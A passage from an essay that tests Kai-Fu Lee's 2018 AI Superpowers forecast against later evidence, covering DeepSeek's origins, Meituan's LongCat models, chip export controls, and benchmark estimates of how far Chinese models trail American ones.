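Liang studied AI at Zhejiang University and then built High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by computer. He said in 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) that many members of its original team worked on AI. By 2023 High-Flyer was the only Chinese company outside the technology giants with 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. DeepSeek therefore began with money, hardware and people who knew the field, and it did not need customers to fund its research.

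In the interview that ChinaTalk translated, Liang rejected much of what Lee had praised. He said Chinese companies had grown used to making money from applications while others did the inventing. In his view, "the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation", rather than the year or two by which people often said China trailed the United States. He thought it pointless to use the business logic of the internet to predict how AI companies would make money.

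V2's low price came from this kind of work. Most Chinese companies were copying the design of Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, which Liang thought was two generations behind in efficiency. A young DeepSeek researcher proposed an alternative to the standard way a model relates each word to earlier ones, and a team spent months making it work. The new method, multi-head latent attention, needed 5 to 13 percent of the memory of the standard one. Most of the V2 team were recent graduates or doctoral students, and none of its members had returned from abroad.

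Lee described long hours, but DeepSeek's researchers rarely work overtime and spend at least half their time on projects they choose themselves, according to the leaked minutes. Liang was trying to impress investors, so his description may be flattering, but he already had a policy in 2024 of letting researchers follow their own ideas.

DeepSeek partly fits Lee's wider argument. It relied on the young local engineers he said China had in large numbers, and it made a known kind of system cheaper, which is implementation, although a new method that took months of research is hard to describe as applying what everyone knew. Neither similarity supports the coliseum account, because DeepSeek's team had not learned its methods by copying rivals or fighting them on price.

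Chips limited DeepSeek more than competition did. In 2024 Liang said the company's problem was American bans on exporting advanced chips and had never been money. Two years later he told investors that Huawei had allocated 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek and that DeepSeek could also get "some noncompliant chips". A founder's toughness might help a company secure chips, but it cannot increase the number that Huawei has made.

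### Meituan's LongCat

The best evidence for Lee comes from Meituan, the company at the center of his story. In June 2026 Meituan released LongCat 2.0, a language model trained entirely on Chinese chips, and by the end of the month it was among the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). Meituan had already published LongCat-Flash, an open-weight model with 560 billion parameters, around the start of September 2025, although Gul dates the company's entry into the field to LongCat 2.0. LongCat 2.0 therefore took at least a year of work, and probably several.

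A food delivery company is an unlikely developer of such a model. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* compared such entrants to Apple and the American delivery company DoorDash building language models from scratch. Meituan kept paying for the work during its costly delivery war of 2025. Wang Xing was willing to enter a crowded new field while defending an old one, as Lee would predict of a gladiator entrepreneur.

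Training on Chinese chips also supports Lee's argument. Most AI software runs best on Nvidia's hardware, so engineers who switch must rewrite parts of it and find faults that others have not encountered. The work is slow and uses known methods, which is the kind of work Lee thinks Chinese engineers do well. A company used to going heavy might be more willing to do it than one that prefers elegant research.

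But it is not clear how much of this came from price wars. Training a model takes specialists, whom Meituan could hire, and its takeover of Lightyear brought in whatever expertise Wang Huiwen had gathered there. The chip makers also deserve part of the credit. American export controls gave every Chinese company a reason to try domestic hardware, including those whose founders had never worked in the voucher business. OpenRouter's ranking is also weak evidence of quality, because it is based on token counts and cheap models attract heavy use. Liu Sha found that Chinese models led there in usage, while American models accounted for more of the spending.

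Knowing who led the LongCat team would largely settle whether Meituan's skills in vouchers and delivery carried over to AI. If managers from those businesses made the important decisions, Meituan would be an example of such a transfer. If Meituan hired researchers and mostly left them alone, its main contribution was money, as with Tencent's investment in DeepSeek.

Experience with price wars may matter more later. Liang said at the 2026 investor meeting that he expected three or four serious competitors to remain in China, according to the transcript published by The Low Down. He expected none of them to make windfall profits, and those with the best control of costs to earn "a bit more". In such a market, the thrift that kept Meituan in business in 2011 could matter as much as a better design.

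## What the account implies for US-China rivalry, and how Lee's forecast fared

Many American readers took Lee's book as a warning. US senators read advance copies, according to The Wire China. The book forecast that China would lead the world in AI within a decade and that smaller countries would have to side with one of the two powers, which Chandler called an "alarming prospect". The political scientist Graham Allison cited the book in The National Interest's *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?* (2019) for Xi Jinping's reaction when a program from the laboratory DeepMind beat the world champion at Go. In a version for Harvard's Belfer Center, Allison and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, wrote that they wanted "to sound an alarm". Rob Atkinson, who reviewed *AI Superpowers* for the New York Journal of Books, concluded from it that the United States should not follow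 Europe in restricting companies' access to data.

Two essays from 2026 make a version of Lee's argument about today's AI companies. Lin argues that market forces drive Chinese AI as much as state direction does, and that Washington based its response on the mistaken assumption that Beijing was in control. Gul draws the more worrying conclusion that China would stay in the contest even if one or two of its companies failed badly, because dozens of them build competitive models, whereas only three American companies compete at the frontier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2025) also noted the "growing depth" of China's AI sector in November 2025, after testing a model from Moonshot.

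The same history can support alarm or doubt because Gul asks how capable the Chinese industry is, while Lin asks who directs it. Beijing could end up with a very strong industry that it never planned. Someone who fears Chinese capability will find the price wars alarming, while someone who doubts that China is running a coordinated race can point out that its companies spend much of their energy fighting one another.

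Gul's argument about resilience has a gap, though. Having many companies protects China against failures that hit them one at a time, but a shortage of advanced chips hits nearly all of them together. Losing access to American models does too, if Chinese laboratories have been training their own models on the American models' outputs (a technique called distillation). Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, names both export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese laboratories.

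Lee now argues against the idea of a state-led race. *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) takes its title from an interview with Lee, who said these companies are not mainly trying to be first to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work. He also denied that China's open-weight models are part of an organized government effort, pointing out that the companies have venture investors to satisfy. *Mapping the China AI Ecosystem with Rui Ma* (Leong, 2026) reports a similar view from Ma, the founder of TechBuzz China, who attributes cheap Chinese AI to brutal domestic competition rather than an export plan.

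Lee is probably right that most of these companies want profits, but this is less reassuring than it sounds. Investors with government ties took part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025, as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes, so private and state money are hard to separate. A company may also build a very powerful system because customers will pay for it. Lee also stands to gain if foreigners see Chinese AI as ordinary business. His company, 01.AI, plans to list in Hong Kong in 2027 and does half its business outside China, according to Stanciuc's *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure* (2026).

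### Scoring the 2018 forecast

In early 2025 The Wire China judged that the world Lee foresaw "has not yet come to pass". China's AI sector was a quarter the size of America's and about as large as Britain's. Arun Sundararajan, a business professor at New York University, called the prediction that China would lead "premature". But in the same months DeepSeek became famous, and American technology stocks lost about $1 trillion in value.

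The deadlines for some of Lee's predictions have passed. He expected China to move ahead in internet AI (such as recommendations) and perception AI (such as face recognition) within five years, according to a review in Judicature. In 2019 he predicted that in about five years roughly half the world would mostly use Chinese software. The larger forecast, as Chandler put it, runs until 2028.

| Claim in 2018 | Evidence by late 2026 | Score |
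|---|---|---|
| No second breakthrough soon | Large language models transformed the field within five years, and American companies led | Mostly wrong |
| Data outweighs elite researchers | Research and computing power have mattered more for language models | Wrong for language models, plausible for some consumer products |
| China leads in applications | Strong products in some areas, but little good evidence on use across the economy | Undecided |
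| Entrepreneurs decide the outcome | Researchers' startups have done better than those of internet veterans | Not supported so far |

Lee could defend his forecast about breakthroughs by arguing that OpenAI was implementing a known method on a huge scale. Google researchers had published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, a year before his book. But this defense would damage the rest of his argument, because it means that Americans won at implementation too.

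Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding made a better objection in *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, their November 2018 review of the book for Foreign Affairs. They argued that deep learning had advanced through a series of small and medium-sized innovations, not one great breakthrough. If so, the age of discovery never really ended, and laboratories doing basic research would keep finding improvements that product companies could not. Lee now concedes part of this, having said in November 2026 that people could reasonably doubt China's ability to make breakthroughs and that the United States was "way ahead".

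The claim about data failed because developers train language models largely on text collected from the internet, so a company gains little from knowing what people in Beijing order for lunch. Zwetsloot and colleagues had similarly criticized Lee's description of China as the "Saudi Arabia of data", arguing that a dataset, unlike oil, is mostly useful for questions about the same subject. They also reported that Tencent struggled to combine data held by its own departments. McAfee found a tension in Lee's case, because if the Chinese market is so unusual that only local companies can succeed there, data from it should be nearly useless elsewhere.

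Lee's best reply is that many valuable products serve the same people who supply the data. Zwetsloot and colleagues accepted that foreigners would struggle to predict which news stories Chinese readers want. Even for such products, additional data eventually helps less. In Atkinson's example, one more picture of a cat improves a system trained on a million pictures far more than one trained on a billion.

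Meanwhile, China produced a growing share of the world's top AI researchers, a resource Lee had played down. The share rose from 29 percent in 2019 to 47 percent by early 2025, according to The Wire China. Some of China's progress since 2018 may therefore have come from having more elite researchers, which would not support Lee's explanation.

The evidence on applications is mixed. ByteDance's video generator, Seedance, is among the most capable of its kind, but Gul reports that the company paused its worldwide release after Hollywood studios threatened to sue. China leads in robots, according to Caixin Global's (2026) summary of Stanford's 2026 AI Index. Neither fact is enough to show a general Chinese lead.

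### Computing power and export controls

Lee did mention computing power in 2018 but treated it as an entry requirement. Zwetsloot and colleagues quote him as writing that once computing power and engineering talent pass a certain threshold, "the quantity of data becomes decisive". But companies kept getting better results from language models by training larger ones on more chips, so there was no obvious point at which a laboratory had enough computing power.

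This favors the United States. American companies control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 percent, according to an essay in Foreign Affairs. The extra computing power lets American companies train larger models and serve more customers. The United States also leads in funding. In an interview relayed by 凤凰网科技's *李开复谈中美AI* (2026), Lee puts Chinese investment in AI at less than a tenth of the American figure. *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models* (Yap, 2026) gives a similar ratio for available funds.

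The main US restrictions on advanced AI chips came after the book, so it would be unfair to blame Lee for not predicting them. But there were signs that chips could become a weakness for China. Zwetsloot and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that China's $150 billion semiconductor fund had invested only $12 billion since 2014, while Samsung spent nearly $27 billion on its chip business in 2017 alone. They used this to show that Chinese government plans often deliver less than they promise, but in hindsight the shortfall was even more important than they suggested.

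Export controls have raised costs without stopping Chinese laboratories. ByteDance, for example, set up sites to train models in Malaysia and Indonesia. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule on Chinese companies' remote access, according to CNAS, an American think tank. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to the research organization RAND, told The Wire China that the Chinese companies had been "remarkably resilient" but that the American advantage could grow over time.

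Lee's account of the controls isn't entirely consistent. He told Fortune that they had shaped the Chinese strategy of building competitive models with fewer resources, but in the same interview he called it a myth that they were the main reason for Chinese thrift, which he attributed to different priorities. Both could be partly true, but DeepSeek is a poor example of voluntary thrift because it was short of chips, not money.

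In September 2026 Lee estimated that DeepSeek might have only 1 to 3 percent of the computing power of its American rivals while producing nearly comparable results, according to 中财网's *李开复重磅发声* (2026). If that is roughly right, DeepSeek's engineers are extraordinarily efficient, but their rivals have at least thirty times as much computing power with which to use the methods DeepSeek publishes.

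### How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates of China's lag in months agree fairly well. Lee says Chinese open-weight models trail by six to twelve months. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen.

CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Its method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The chance that a model solves a task depends on the model's ability (θ) minus the task's difficulty (δ):

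p = σ(θ − δ)

Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference makes GPT-5.5's odds about 12.5 times higher (3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5). On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

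DeepSeek's own tests suggested a lag of only about two months. CAISI is part of a rival country's government, which is a reason for some caution, but it committed to its tests in advance, included some that were not public, and reproduced DeepSeek's result on one public test. A similar disagreement followed the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests Moonshot published (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026), but British and American government testers found it significantly below the frontier at hacking tasks (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

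Estimates of the gap in percent are much less reliable. Stanford's 2026 index put it at 2.7 percent. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent for June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported about 3 percent in October. By early December the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, 28 percent below Claude Fable 5.2's score of 65.

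Kimi's fall in the Artificial Analysis ranking reflects a harder test, not a sudden decline in Chinese models. 祁 (2026) explains in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* that the index was made harder in late October, and that the same Kimi model ranked fourth in the world on the old version and twelfth on the new one. Gaps between models look small on tests where every good model scores close to the maximum. CAISI's results show the same effect. V4 Pro scored 90 percent to GPT-5.5's 96 on a public set of science questions, but 44 percent to 78 on a private test of software engineering.

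A lag that stays constant in months can still become more serious if progress speeds up. 祁, who runs an AI business, suspects that this is beginning to happen because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help develop their successors. Laboratories with better models and more chips would benefit first, which would be nearly the opposite of Lee's age of implementation.

### Lee's revised forecast

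Lee now compares American AI to the iPhone and Chinese AI to Android phones. American companies may earn high margins on the best products, while Chinese companies sell something almost as good to many more people at low prices. In 2018 he expected more data to give Chinese companies better AI. His new forecast requires only that their AI be cheaper. This fits the coliseum account more naturally, since he thinks Chinese companies learned thrift and speed from the price wars.

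CAISI's tests give the new forecast modest support. V4 Pro cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests, but the difference ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. The comparison with Android also does not settle who would make money. Google could give Android away because it earned money from advertising, while many phone makers earned very little. A laboratory that publishes its model for anyone to run needs a similar source of income.

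### Diffusion across the economy

Ding thinks China's success in consumer apps has hidden its weakness at spreading new technology to ordinary businesses. AI, like electricity, is a general-purpose technology, and a country gains most by spreading it through the whole economy. Ding argues that the United States rose after 1870 largely because manufacturers in almost every industry adopted machine tools, not because Americans dominated the most important inventions. Lee also plays down invention, but he and Ding disagree about whether China is good at implementation. Lee studied founders who built consumer apps, while Ding looks at whether ordinary businesses use new technology.

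Ding's figures show China trailing the United States in the use of digital technology, but most are old. In 2013 only 5 percent of China's small and medium-sized companies used cloud hosting. In 2018 more than 85 percent of American companies used cloud computing, over twice the Chinese rate. By 2020 fewer than a tenth of China's smaller companies had started projects that used data-based predictions to improve their business. Ding also cites an international index of access to and use of communications technology, on which China ranked 83rd, 67 places below the United States.

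Lee's defenders could reply that these numbers predate cheap language models. McAfee points out that phone payments spread quickly in China partly because so many people could not get credit cards. A small factory might likewise start using AI without first buying years' worth of older software. Prices have also fallen since Ding listed the cost of adapting models among the obstacles. But cheap models do not remove the other obstacles Ding describes, such as a shortage of trained people and poor performance on specialized industrial work. Lee himself said in December 2026 that many companies had not raised profits by even 5 percent through AI, though he was talking about large companies in general.

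Ding's older figures justify doubt about Lee's claim that China leads in AI applications, but they can't show that the claim is false in 2026. Current counts of how many Chinese and American companies in each industry use AI in their daily work would do more to settle the question than another comparison of models.

### Conduct, the state and the arms race

Atkinson objects that Lee makes misconduct sound charming. He argues that much of what Lee calls copying was theft, and that founders who tried to have competitors arrested lacked basic moral values and were not "lean gladiators." McAfee worries that companies built on fraud tend to remain fraudulent. He also asks whether European customers would choose Chinese AI when a government could interfere with it at will.

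Atkinson's objection applies most strongly to stolen code and sabotage, and less to Wang Xing's group-buying site, because nobody owns the idea of selling discount vouchers. Open-weight models partly address McAfee's question about trust. A European company can run one on its own computers, where neither the developer nor Beijing can switch it off, though hidden flaws would remain a risk.

Reviewers also disagreed about the state's role. In *James McGregor reviews Kai-Fu Lee’s forthcoming book, ‘AI Superpowers’*, McGregor, a friend of Lee's, admired Lee's account of a "highly inefficient and extraordinarily effective" system in which officials competed to fund startups. Atkinson thought Lee treated too lightly subsidies that broke at least the spirit of world trade rules. Zwetsloot and colleagues had nearly the opposite complaint, that Lee overestimated how well such programs work. If Atkinson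 is right that subsidies mattered greatly, the founders deserve less credit than Lee gives them.

Zwetsloot and colleagues worried most about the effect on American policy. An exaggerated picture of Chinese strength could encourage each country to treat the other's gain as its own loss, and might lead governments to deploy accident-prone weapons too early. Lee shared this concern, and in his last chapter he compared AI competition to the early export of steam engines and lightbulbs. The reviewers thought this came too late in a book whose title and tone had already invited headlines about Chinese supremacy.

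Lee can fairly answer that he was forecasting commercial success and that others turned it into a military contest. His recent remarks about profit also support the reviewers' case better than his book did. But there would be pressure to race even if nobody exaggerated. If Chinese companies are six to twelve months behind, American companies have a reason to hurry even if their Chinese competitors only want to make money.
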